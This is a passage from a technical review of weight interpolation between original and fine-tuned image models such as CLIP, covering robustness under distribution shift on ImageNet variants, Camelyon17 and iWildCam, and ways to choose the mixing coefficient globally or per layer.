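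ImageNet-C accuracy generally fell as α rose for all three tasks, so the original model was usually the most accurate on corrupted images, the edited model the least, and the blends in between. Blending made the edited model more robust, but only by avoiding part of the accuracy loss caused by the edit. This fits the explanation based on different errors, since CLIP learns very little from pictures of digits and roads about recognizing objects in corrupted photos.

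### Single layers against the whole encoder

The loss in ImageNet-C accuracy depends on which layer is fine-tuned. For each task, Brown and colleagues found that fine-tuning some single layers preserved more ImageNet-C accuracy than fine-tuning the whole model, while fine-tuning others preserved less. The better layers had this advantage only near α = 1 on MNIST and SVHN, but at every α tested on KITTI.

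The best single layer's lead near α = 1 has little practical value, because few users would choose such a blend. On MNIST and SVHN, PAINT's blends at α = 0.5 were already close to the fine-tuned models. The gap was wider on KITTI, so a user may well want a larger α there, and patching a well-chosen single layer could then preserve some robustness. As with the clean-accuracy curves, though, part of that layer's lead may be due to chance, because it is the best of many.

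Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A also generally fell as α rose, so the drop is not specific to synthetic corruptions. Some single layers again beat full fine-tuning over part of the range of α.

Brown and colleagues also plotted accuracy on each corruption type separately, because an average over types could hide that a blend is accurate on fog but inaccurate on noise. They plotted this accuracy against both α and accuracy on the new task. The plots against new-task accuracy give the fairer comparison, since two edits with the same α may differ in accuracy on the new task.

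### Do single-layer edits have effective robustness?

On MNIST and SVHN, full fine-tuning gave better clean accuracy than fine-tuning single layers at the same accuracy on the new task. But it did not have higher ImageNet-C accuracy at every α, which Brown and colleagues argue it should have if ImageNet-C accuracy simply followed clean accuracy. They therefore suspect that single-layer edits have some effective robustness, meaning more accuracy under shift than their clean accuracy would predict.

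There is a gap in this argument, because it compares clean accuracy at equal task accuracy but ImageNet-C accuracy at equal α. An invented example shows how the two can disagree:

| Invented example | New task | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, α = 0.5 | 97% | 75% | 60% |
| Full fine-tuning, α = 1 | 99% | 72% | 57% |
| One layer, α = 1 | 97% | 74% | 59% |

When both methods score 97% on the new task, full fine-tuning has higher clean accuracy than the single-layer edit. At α = 1, the single-layer edit has higher ImageNet-C accuracy because it has learned less of the new task and kept more of its clean accuracy. In every row, ImageNet-C accuracy is exactly 15 points below clean accuracy, so differences in clean accuracy are enough to explain the ImageNet-C results without effective robustness.

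A proper test would plot ImageNet-C accuracy against clean accuracy for all the blends and compare the two methods where their clean accuracy is equal. The function β, which gives the accuracy expected under shift, then has the same value for both models and cancels out:

ρ(one layer) − ρ(full) = Acc_C(one layer) − Acc_C(full).

The test therefore doesn't need a fitted baseline, which would be hard to choose for CLIP anyway. It would need several training runs per method and separate sets of images for picking the layer and measuring its advantage. Brown and colleagues leave the question to future work. They also ask whether effective robustness declines when only an early layer is fine-tuned, as earlier studies found it does with full and last-layer fine-tuning.

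### ImageNet-RIB

The 1-LI study covers one CLIP model and three unrelated tasks, so it can't show how far its results depend on the model or the edit. Hwang and colleagues varied both in a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark). It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet: ImageNet-V2, -A, -R, -Sketch, -C, -Cartoon and -Drawing, and ObjectNet. The Cartoon and Drawing sets are software-generated versions of ImageNet's validation photographs. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one of the eight datasets, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each dataset.

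The score for fine-tuning on dataset i is the average change in accuracy on the other n − 1 datasets,

RI_i = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} [A_i(j) − A_0(j)],

where A_i(j) is the accuracy on dataset j after the edit and A_0(j) the accuracy before it. The mean over all eight choices of i is the mRI (mean robustness improvement). The baseline is always the original model, so a positive score for a blend is a real gain and not just a recovery.

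Fine-tuning runs for ten passes through the chosen dataset, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001. The blends use α = 0.5. In the main experiments, all the models, including those that began as CLIP, had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet's training set. The "original model" is the network after that step and before the benchmark's own fine-tuning.

### A large recovery that falls short

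The clearest example of partial recovery is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on the 50,000 pictures of ImageNet-Sketch. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 62.6% on ImageNet-C and 65.9% on ImageNet-R, and it averaged 62.0% over the seven test sets. The accuracies in the table are these starting scores plus Hwang and colleagues' average changes. The sketch accuracies are for the training images.

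| Model | Sketches | Average of the seven other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.9% | 62.0% |
| Edited, all layers | 98.0% | 13.5% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Edited, last layer only | 74.1% | 60.7% |

The edit lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 48.5 points, and blending recovered only 17.5 of them. The blend is therefore still 31 points below the original model, even though it is more than twice as accurate as the edited model. Reporting only the comparison with the edited model could make blending look like a great success.

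The blend compares even less well with the last row, where training only the last layer gave nearly the same accuracy on the sketches and lowered the average on the other sets by just 1.3 points. For this model and training recipe, avoiding the loss of accuracy would have been much better than repairing it by blending.

Of the eight cases, ImageNet-Sketch is the worst for blending. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, the same model lost 35.4 points, and blending recovered about two thirds of them.

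In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues reported ImageNet-C accuracy separately. They fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's validation photographs, from which ImageNet-C was made. The OpenAI model learned to classify 99.9% of these photographs correctly, but its accuracy on corrupted versions of them fell from 62.6% to 45.7%. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet improved from 56.0% to 59.5%. The OpenAI model's drop is more surprising because the overlap between training and test images should have helped both models.

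### How the loss grows with α

Hwang and colleagues also searched for the best blend among nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. Their α is the share of the original weights, so the table below uses 1 − α. All four models are ViT-B/16s, and the ImageNet models used AugReg, which combines image augmentation and regularisation.

| Pretraining | mRI, α = 0 | mRI, best blend | mRI, α = 0.5 | mRI, α = 1 |
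|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 0 | −1.6 (α = 0.1) | −18.1 | −38.0 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 0 | −2.4 (α = 0.1) | −21.6 | −38.1 |
| ImageNet-21K | 0 | +2.3 (α = 0.3) | +1.7 | −5.5 |
| ImageNet | 0 | +4.7 (α = 0.6) | +3.6 | +1.3 |

For the two CLIP models, every blend tested did worse on average than the original model, even though α was chosen using the test results, which favours the blend. The best blend was the one closest to the original. The ImageNet models do gain from blending, and the best blend for the last of them contains more of the edited weights than of the original ones.

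The LAION-2B model is also an exception to a pattern in the WiSE-FT experiments, where a blend always did at least as well as picking one of the two models at random for each image. At α = 0.5, random picking would give an mRI of about −19.1 (half of −38.1), but the blend's mRI is lower, at −21.6. Fine-tuning probably moved the weights too far. Averaging weights resembles averaging outputs only when the weight changes are small, and Lucas and colleagues found bumps along the interpolation line mostly after large changes.

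Results with a different optimiser support this explanation. When Hwang and colleagues replaced SGD with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the fine-tuned LAION-2B model's mRI rose from −38.1 to −4.8, and the model still learned the fine-tuning images almost perfectly. For OpenAI's CLIP without the earlier ImageNet fine-tuning, the drop shrank from 31.2 points to 0.9. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 was more damaging than SGD, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the difference.

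The PAINT and 1-LI experiments used AdamW at the lower of these two rates, so the collapse in ImageNet-RIB is a poor guide to how much accuracy a PAINT or 1-LI patch would lose. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32 on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, lowered its clean accuracy from about 60% to 5.7% and its ImageNet-C accuracy from 35.9% to 2.6%. PAINT's fine-tuning on car models lowered the larger ViT-L/14's clean accuracy by only 2.4 points.

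The size of the fine-tuning dataset also affects accuracy. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet's training set, and accuracy on both clean and shifted images fell sharply when the subsets were small. Changing the learning rate or training length didn't remove the effect. WiSE-FT's main experiments used all 1.28 million training images, which probably helps explain why its interpolated models did so much better.

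### Networks whose blends fall below both models

Interpolating the weights doesn't always limit the loss of accuracy. Hwang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with CLIP-type models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet and whose last layer was made of caption vectors. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design, and SigLIP is a Google model similar to CLIP.

| Model | Pretraining images | mRI, edited | mRI, α = 0.5 |
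|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million | −31.2 | −14.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | −33.0 | −17.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | −7.3 | +1.7 |
| ConvNeXt | LAION-2B | −16.9 | −4.3 |
| SigLIP | WebLI | −21.3 | −4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's 400 million | −24.1 | −29.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Conceptual-12M | −7.1 | −8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | −2.6 | −3.4 |

For all three CLIP ResNets, the blend was on average less robust than both the original and the edited model. Ilharco and colleagues had also found CLIP's ResNets harder to patch than its vision transformers. Batch normalisation seemed a possible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also uses it and went from −5.2 after fine-tuning to +1.2 after blending.

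A CLIP model's blend can be more accurate than the original model. The LAION-100M model lost little accuracy in fine-tuning, and its blend scored 1.7 points above the original. The three other CLIP ViT-B/32 models, pretrained on 400 million images or more, each lost over 23 points in fine-tuning, and their blends scored 9.5 to 17.5 points below their originals.

### Blends that beat the original on corrupted images

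For some edits, blending raises ImageNet-C accuracy above its original level. The best evidence comes from the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues report its accuracy on each test set, which was 56.0% on ImageNet-C and 38.0% on ImageNet-R before any edit. The blend's ImageNet-C figures below are rounded down to whole percentages.

| Fine-tuned on | ImageNet-C, edited | ImageNet-C, α = 0.5 | ImageNet-R, edited | ImageNet-R, α = 0.5 |
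|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 57.4% | 58% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 53.5% | 57% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 52.0% | 59% | – | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.8% | 57% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| ObjectNet | 52.3% | 57% | 36.3% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 51.3% | 56% | 40.5% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 56.0% | 59% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet-C | – | – | 37.0% | 41.3% |

Five of the seven edits lowered ImageNet-C accuracy, but none of the blends scored below the original model, and six scored at least one point higher. On ImageNet-R, all seven blends beat the original.

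Some rows are less convincing because their datasets overlap. ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C all come from the same validation photographs, so a model fine-tuned on the cartoons has already trained on the objects in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R share some images, which probably accounts for much of the jump to 59.1%. The ImageNet-C gains after fine-tuning on ImageNet-V2, -A, -R, -Sketch or ObjectNet don't have this problem, because those datasets use separately collected pictures.

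The edit on ImageNet-R's paintings and sculptures shows where such a gain can come from:

| | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 56.0% | 71% |
| Edited | 69.8% | 52.0% | 74% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 79.1% | at least 59% | at least 75% |

The edited model was less accurate than the original on both clean and corrupted images, but it lost a smaller share of its accuracy to corruption. It had apparently learned something useful for corrupted images while forgetting other things about ImageNet. Interpolating between the two models' weights restored nearly all the clean accuracy and kept the smaller relative loss under corruption. This is also a gain in effective robustness, because clean accuracy, which is used to predict accuracy under corruption, is almost the same as the original model's.

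One possible reason is that paintings and sculptures have unusual textures, so fine-tuning on them makes the model rely more on shape, which often remains recognizable under noise and blur. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

What the edit teaches the model, and how much it makes the model forget, seem to matter more to whether blending improves on the original model than whether the shift is natural or synthetic. WiSE-FT's blend of CLIP ViT-L/14@336px beat both its endpoints on all five natural shifts, while Brown and colleagues' 1-LI curves mostly fall on ImageNet-C. But their curves also fall on ImageNet-R, a natural shift, and blending improves the ImageNet-trained model on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

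Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet itself may even help more with corruptions than with some natural shifts. Hwang and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/16 both without and with this fine-tuning:

| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ImageNet fine-tuning | 64.4% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| With ImageNet fine-tuning | 85.3% | 62.6% | 65.9% |

Here the edited model scores 24 points higher than the original on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, but lower on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. To improve on both models, a blend would have to beat the edited model on ImageNet-C and the original on ImageNet-R. The comparison is rough because the models came from two software libraries and may have processed the images differently, but the ImageNet-C difference is too large to dismiss.

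Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) provide another comparison on natural shifts in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet five times and averaged the weights of the five resulting models, excluding the original model.

| Model | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Average of the four shifts |
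|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.2% | 62.0% | 76.4% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Edited | 83.7% | 73.9% | 65.0% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 56.5% |
| Average of five edited models | 84.4% | 74.9% | 68.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 60.0% |

The average of the five beats the original by 0.9 points overall, with large gains on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch but losses of more than six points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT's blend of the same architecture beat the original by 4.9 points over its five shifts. The two studies trained their models differently and used slightly different test sets, but the gap suggests that including the original weights has a benefit that averaging more edited models doesn't.

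Restoring original weights during training is not a substitute for blending them in afterwards. Mixout resets a random selection of weights to their original values at every training step. In the same experiment, it averaged 54.4% on the four shifts, 2.1 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that resetting to fixed weights limits what the model can learn, and that drawing a new selection at every step makes the partial networks too similar for averaging to help.

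Their own method, GMixout, trains a random tenth of the weights for many steps, then blends the result with the weights from before those steps, usually at α = 0.5. It then selects another random tenth and repeats the process from the blended weights. GMixout averaged 60.7% on the four shifts, 1.6 points above the original CLIP, but, like the average of five models, it lost accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

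### Do smaller edits preserve more robustness?

In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown and colleagues claimed that constrained edits as a class preserve more robustness. They noted only in an appendix that some single-layer edits do worse than full fine-tuning on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, so the size of the edit can't be the only factor. *Edit at your own risk* says this in its main text. This weaker claim fits the curves better, since every single-layer edit changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but only some keep more accuracy.

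ImageNet-RIB gives some support to the idea that restricting an edit helps. Fine-tuning only the last layer of the OpenAI model lowered its mRI by 2.0 points, while fine-tuning the whole model lowered it by 38.0. But the choice of restriction matters. On the same model, the low-rank method LoRA gave an mRI of −3.6 when the model had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet and −49.2 when it had not. Without that earlier fine-tuning, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning, which scored −31.2.

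Aminbeidokhti and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of restricting an edit from the effect of blending. They trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on the sketches in DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles, and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art.

| Training on sketches | Weights trained at a time | Repeated blending | Accuracy on the other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | – | – | 72.8% |
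| Ordinary fine-tuning | all | no | 62.4% |
| Blending only | all | yes | 68.3% |
| Fixed random selection | about a tenth | no | 72.0% |
| GMixout | about a tenth | yes | 75.3% |

Blending alone recovered a little over half of the loss from ordinary fine-tuning. Training a fixed tenth of the weights avoided nearly all of it, and only the combination beat the original model. However, GMixout can change most of the network over a whole run, because each new selection lets it change different weights. The benefit may therefore come from making many restricted changes in turn, which differs from confining the edit to one layer. The shifts tested were also natural changes in style, so the result may not carry over to noise and blur.

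## Choosing the mixing coefficient, for the whole network or layer by layer

Many of the blends described so far use α = 0.5, but Hwang and colleagues tried nine values and found that the best ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Trying another α requires another round of testing but no training. Choosing which images to test on is harder, because a user rarely has labelled examples of the shift the model will meet after deployment.

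### Selection rules

PAINT uses the mixing coefficient that maximises average held-out accuracy on the patching and supported tasks. This suits a patch for an unrelated task, where improving accuracy on the new task can lower it on the old ones. WiSE-FT involves only one task, and the trade-off is between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when the user knows nothing about the shift, and leave the search for a better value to future work. Another option is to maximise validation accuracy on the fine-tuning task alone, which requires no shifted images but doesn't account for accuracy on them.

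The best α also depends on the amount of training data. In one experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer, with 1 to 50 images per class, and averaged the results over seven datasets. With one image per class, the original model beat the fine-tuned one, and blends with a small α did best. With more images, the fine-tuned model was better and the best α was larger.

### Accuracy at each α in WiSE-FT

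The appendix to the WiSE-FT paper lists accuracy in steps of 0.05. These are some of the rows for CLIP ViT-B/16 with the whole image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 49.8% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.9% | 60.8% | 65.7% | 79.4% | 52.5% | 50.8% | 55.7% |
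| 0.3 | 78.9% | 63.3% | 70.6% | 80.1% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 60.6% | 73.2% | 75.2% | 47.4% | 52.4% | 55.0% |
| 1 (edited) | 81.3% | 53.8% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 46.3% | 49.6% |

The best α is about 0.7 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, 0.4 for the average of the five shifts, and 0.3 or slightly less for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

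A user who cares only about ImageNet might choose α = 0.7. Compared with α = 0.5, this raises ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers average accuracy under distribution shift by 2.4 points. On ImageNet-A, the blend scores 7.2 points below the best blend and 2.4 points below the original model, though still 10.7 points above the edited model. A user who chooses α = 0.3 to do well on ImageNet-A loses 3.7 points on ImageNet.

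Every blend in the full table from α = 0.05 to α = 0.55 beats the original model on all six test sets. A user who only wants to avoid losing accuracy to the edit therefore has a wide range of values to choose from here, but one who wants the last percentage point or two of accuracy has to know the distribution shift.

The default α = 0.5 can still do much worse than the best α. On the video set YTBB-Robust, the blend at α = 0.5 fell 6.1 points below the original model's 95.8% accuracy, while the best α gives 96.0%.

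### How the best value depends on the two models

Wortsman and colleagues published similar tables for five other models, which allow a comparison of selection rules. The second column below gives the edited model's average accuracy on the five shifts minus the original model's. The other columns give the blend's average accuracy on the shifts under different rules, with α in brackets. Where several values of α tie, the table uses the smallest.

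| Model | Edited minus original | Best α for the shifts | α = 0.5 | Highest ImageNet accuracy | Smallest α within one point of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | −7.8 | 85.0% (0.10) | 83.4% | 83.4% (0.50) | 85.0% (0.10) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | −4.7 | 77.4% (0.35) | 76.9% | 76.0% (0.60) | 77.3% (0.40) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | −4.3 | 63.5% (0.40) | 63.0% | 61.4% (0.65) | 63.0% (0.50) |
| BASIC-M | −1.3 | 77.4% (0.45) | 77.3% | 76.1% (0.75) | 77.3% (0.40) |
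| ALIGN | +0.4 | 78.4% (0.45) | 78.4% | 76.2% (0.90) | 78.0% (0.65) |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | +4.5 | 72.5% (0.60) | 72.1% | 71.2% (0.90) | 72.5% (0.70) |

The best α rises with the fine-tuned model's advantage under shift. Fine-tuning lowers BASIC-L's accuracy under shift by 7.8 points and raises the JFT model's by 4.5, and their best values of α are 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. We would expect this pattern if each model contributes according to its accuracy on the shifted images.

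Choosing the α with the highest ImageNet accuracy lowers accuracy under shift by 1.3 to 2.2 points compared with the best α. The default of 0.5 lowers it by at most half a point for five of the models but by 1.6 points for BASIC-L, whose blend then falls below the original model's 84.1%.

The last column uses a compromise, the smallest α whose ImageNet accuracy is within one point of the highest. The ImageNet curve is nearly flat around its peak, so giving up a little accuracy there allows a much smaller α. For all six models, this choice gives an average accuracy under shift within half a point of the best possible, and it requires no shifted images. The method is unproven, though, because the one-point tolerance is arbitrary, all six edits are fine-tuning on ImageNet, and all the shifts are natural.

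The same rule would be a poor choice for an unrelated patch such as MNIST, because accuracy on the patching task's validation images does not measure the effect on ImageNet accuracy. Choosing α for such a patch also requires held-out images from a supported task, including some corrupted ones if accuracy on corrupted images matters. ImageNet-C's four extra corruption types would be suitable, since Hendrycks and Dietterich set them aside for tuning. Brown and colleagues' curves suggest that the best α for corrupted images alone would usually be close to 0, so the user would have to decide how many points of accuracy gained on the new task justify losing one on ImageNet-C.

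### Choosing α on the test sets

Papers often report results for a blend at its "optimal" α. Wortsman and colleagues report results at both α = 0.5 and the optimal α, which they find separately for each test set. The optimal-α results are upper limits, because nobody can tune α on the labels of images the model has yet to see.

Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, go further and choose their released model's α this way. The model, a fine-tuned version of SigLIP2, finds fashion products that match a text query. They tested ten values of α and kept the one that maximised the smallest margin over their baselines across all evaluation benchmarks. They call this standard practice in WiSE-FT and argue that the risk of overfitting is minimal, because the two models being interpolated are fixed and α is the only number chosen.

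The argument has some merit, because accuracy changes smoothly along the line, so ten neighbouring blends offer far less opportunity for a lucky result than ten unrelated models would. But their rule raises the margin that is closest to zero. On the Fashion200k benchmark, Xue and Xu report that their model finds 28.6% of the relevant products in its top ten results, against 28.3% for the best competitor. The choice of α could have produced a lead as small as 0.3 points over 2,000 queries. It is less likely to explain their larger leads on the other benchmarks.

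Even without overfitting, an α that suits the benchmarks may not suit the user's own images. Suppose we choose α by average accuracy on four of the shifted sets in the WiSE-FT table for ViT-B/16, then test on the fifth. Compared with the best α for the fifth set, this loses 2.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, 0.8 on ImageNet-A and at most 0.5 on each of the others. The average loss is about 0.8 points, hardly better than the 1.0 points lost by using α = 0.5 throughout. Labelled images from four other shifts therefore help little here, presumably because different shifts favour different values of α.

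### Camelyon17: an original model at chance

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that α = 0.5 fails badly on Camelyon17, where the model must decide whether a small microscope image of tissue shows a tumour. The test images come from a different hospital than the training images. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on either the full training set of about 302,000 images or subsets with 1,500 to 15,000 images per class, and tested three values of α.

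| Training images | α | Same hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (original) | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| Full set | 0.5 | 75.7% | 70.6% |
| Full set | 1 (edited) | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| Subsets, averaged | 0.5 | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Subsets, averaged | 1 (edited) | 91.2% | 87.7% |

With the full training set, the blend is 23.7 points less accurate than the edited model on the new hospital's images. It beats the original model by 19 points, but that comparison means little because guessing would score 50%.

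The blend even does worse than choosing one of the two models at random for each image, which would score 72.9% on the new hospital after full training and 69.6% after training on the subsets. In the ImageNet experiments, WiSE-FT's blends always beat this random choice. An original model that cannot do the task still has half the weight in the blend. If it gives nearly the same answer for every image, for example, it may shift many of the edited model's correct answers towards that answer. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation, or any α between 0.5 and 1, so a blend at α = 0.9 might still help.

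They rightly chose α = 1 because it had the highest accuracy on validation images from the same hospitals. They report that WiSE-FT is the only method that improves robustness on Camelyon17 at every training-set size. But a WiSE-FT model with α = 1 is the fine-tuned model, so the improvement does not come from blending.

### iWildCam: conflicting results

Studies disagree on whether blending helps on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs. Wortsman and colleagues found that it raised the edited model's score on new camera locations by 6.2 points. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested the same kind of blend on models from several fine-tuning methods, and it lowered the score every time. When the models were trained on DomainNet sketches, blending always raised accuracy on the other styles.

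| Fine-tuning method | DomainNet, edited | DomainNet, α = 0.5 | iWildCam, edited | iWildCam, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.4% | 75.2% | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| Average of five models | 65.9% | 75.7% | 37.6% | 32.3% |
| LoRA | 71.0% | 75.6% | 35.9% | 23.2% |
| GMixout | 75.3% | 76.4% | 38.4% | 34.2% |

The original CLIP scored 72.8% on DomainNet's other styles, and all four blends there scored higher. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by one blend does almost as well as GMixout without a final blend, so GMixout's advantage on this task looks much smaller than it does in a comparison with the unblended models. On iWildCam, the original scored only 12.7%, and blending lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 12.7 points relative to the edited models in the table.

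Aminbeidokhti and colleagues label the unblended iWildCam scores macro-F1, which gives every species equal weight, and the blended ones micro-F1, which gives every picture equal weight. However, the original model has exactly the same scores under both labels, which would be unlikely if the measures differed. One label is probably a mistake, and the fall in the scores is probably real.

Singh and colleagues also blended CLIP on iWildCam, and the three studies differ in several ways:

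| iWildCam | Wortsman and colleagues | Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP model | ViT-L/14@336px | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
| Passes through the training images | 10 by default | 20 | 12 or 24 |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 by default | tuned, from 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.000001 or 0.00001 |
| Captions for the classes | written for this dataset | "a photo of a" and the class name | taken from WiSE-FT |
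| Measure | macro-F1 | macro-F1 (see above) | average accuracy per class |
| Original, new locations | 15.5% | 12.7% | 16.8% |
| Edited, new locations | 39.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Blend, new locations | 46.1% | 31.1% | 44.9% |

Singh and colleagues compare their blend with a model from a different fine-tuning method, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network. That model scored 33.9%. Without the score of their own edited model, we can't tell how much of the 11-point difference comes from blending. Still, Singh and colleagues' high score with ViT-B/16 makes it less likely that the smaller network alone caused the failure. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues allowed much higher rates in their search and trained for longer than Wortsman and colleagues. Both differences would move the weights further from the original and make the midpoint of the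 line less reliable. The generic captions may also have contributed by giving the blend a worse last layer. No study changed these settings one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues attribute the contrast between their two datasets to the original model's accuracy, which is high on DomainNet and low on iWildCam. More generally, the original model must already have learned something useful for classifying the shifted images, but its accuracy on them need not be good. WiSE-FT's blends beat the edited models on iWildCam and on the satellite images of FMoW, where the original models scored 15.5% and 23.8% respectively. iWildCam's 15.5% across 182 species is poor but far above chance, whereas 51.6% on two classes is almost exactly chance.

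Users would have seen the failures on validation images from the fine-tuning task. On Camelyon17, the blend was 23.8 points worse than the edited model even on images from the same hospitals. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' iWildCam experiment, blending after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on familiar camera locations from 46.5% to 38.6%. Where WiSE-FT helped on iWildCam, it also raised this score, from 52.1% to 55.8%.

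On FMoW, choosing the highest validation score would favor the edited model, which scored 73.3% on familiar images, over the α = 0.5 blend, which scored 73.0% but was 3.5 points better in the worst region. Allowing a one-point loss on the validation images, as in the comparison of the six ImageNet models, would permit the blend on FMoW and still rule out α = 0.5 on Camelyon17.

### A coefficient for each layer

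A single α assumes that every layer should keep the same share of its edit. We can instead give each layer *l* its own coefficient:

θ^(l) = (1 − α_l)θ0^(l) + α_lθ1^(l).

Choosing a separate coefficient for each block raises two problems. First, the search is much larger. Testing 11 values of a single α takes 11 tests, but testing every combination for a network with 12 blocks would take 11¹², or about three trillion. Second, unequal coefficients take the blend off the straight line between the two models, so evidence that accuracy stays high along that line does not cover it. For example, a blend might combine the original's early layers with the edited model's late ones. Those layers have never been used together, and the error term in the earlier two-weight network shows how the effect of changing one can depend on the change in the other.

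LiNeS, a method from 2024, reduces the search to two numbers by making the coefficient a linear function of depth:

α_l = a + b(l − 1)/(L − 1),

where L is the number of layers. With a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and 12 blocks, the first block keeps 20% of its edit, the sixth about 56% and the last all of it. The user needs held-out images only to choose a and b, as with PAINT's single α. The idea is that early layers compute general features, which many tasks share, while late layers are more specialised.

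That assumption suits an edit for a new set of classes better than one for a new kind of image. Lee and colleagues found that tuning the first few layers worked best for corrupted images. If an edit's useful changes are in those layers, scaling them down would remove what the user wanted. In the 1-LI results, the best layer varied from task to task, which is further evidence against using one depth profile for every edit.

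MonoSoup, from 2026, divides the edit within each layer. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple rank-one changes,

W_1 − W_0 = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where each v_i is a direction in the layer's input, u_i is the matching direction in its output, and σ_i is the strength of the change. The list of strengths is the spectrum of the edit. A single α shrinks all of these changes equally, whereas MonoSoup reweights parts of the edit according to the spectrum. Computing the spectrum takes only the two sets of weights and no images. The spectrum shows which changes are large, however, and a large change need not be the one that helps or harms accuracy on shifted images.

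### Learning a coefficient for each weight tensor

*AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent to learn a separate coefficient for each tensor, one of the several arrays that hold a layer's weights. The paper studies continual learning, in which a model has to learn new classes in stages without forgetting the old ones. Its network, based on AudioCLIP, matches sounds, pictures and text, and learns sound classes from the AudioSet collection in eight phases.

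Both models in the blend have been through this training. One comes from ordinary fine-tuning in each phase, and the other from a method that limits forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation. AlphaWiSE therefore doesn't blend an edited model with its original, but the same calculation would work for that pair. For tensor p, the blend is

θ_p = α_p θ_p^un + (1 − α_p)θ_p^reg, with α_p = 1/(1 + e^(−β_p)).

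Here "un" marks the ordinary fine-tuned model and "reg" the more stable one. Training keeps the weights of both models fixed and adjusts β_p, which can be any number. The formula keeps α_p between 0 and 1. Every β_p starts at 0, so every α_p starts at 0.5.

The loss L is low when the blended network matches each sound, picture or caption to its true partner and not to others in the batch, much as in CLIP's pretraining. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to one coefficient is

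∂L/∂β_p = α_p(1 − α_p)⟨∇_{θ_p}L, θ_p^un − θ_p^reg⟩.

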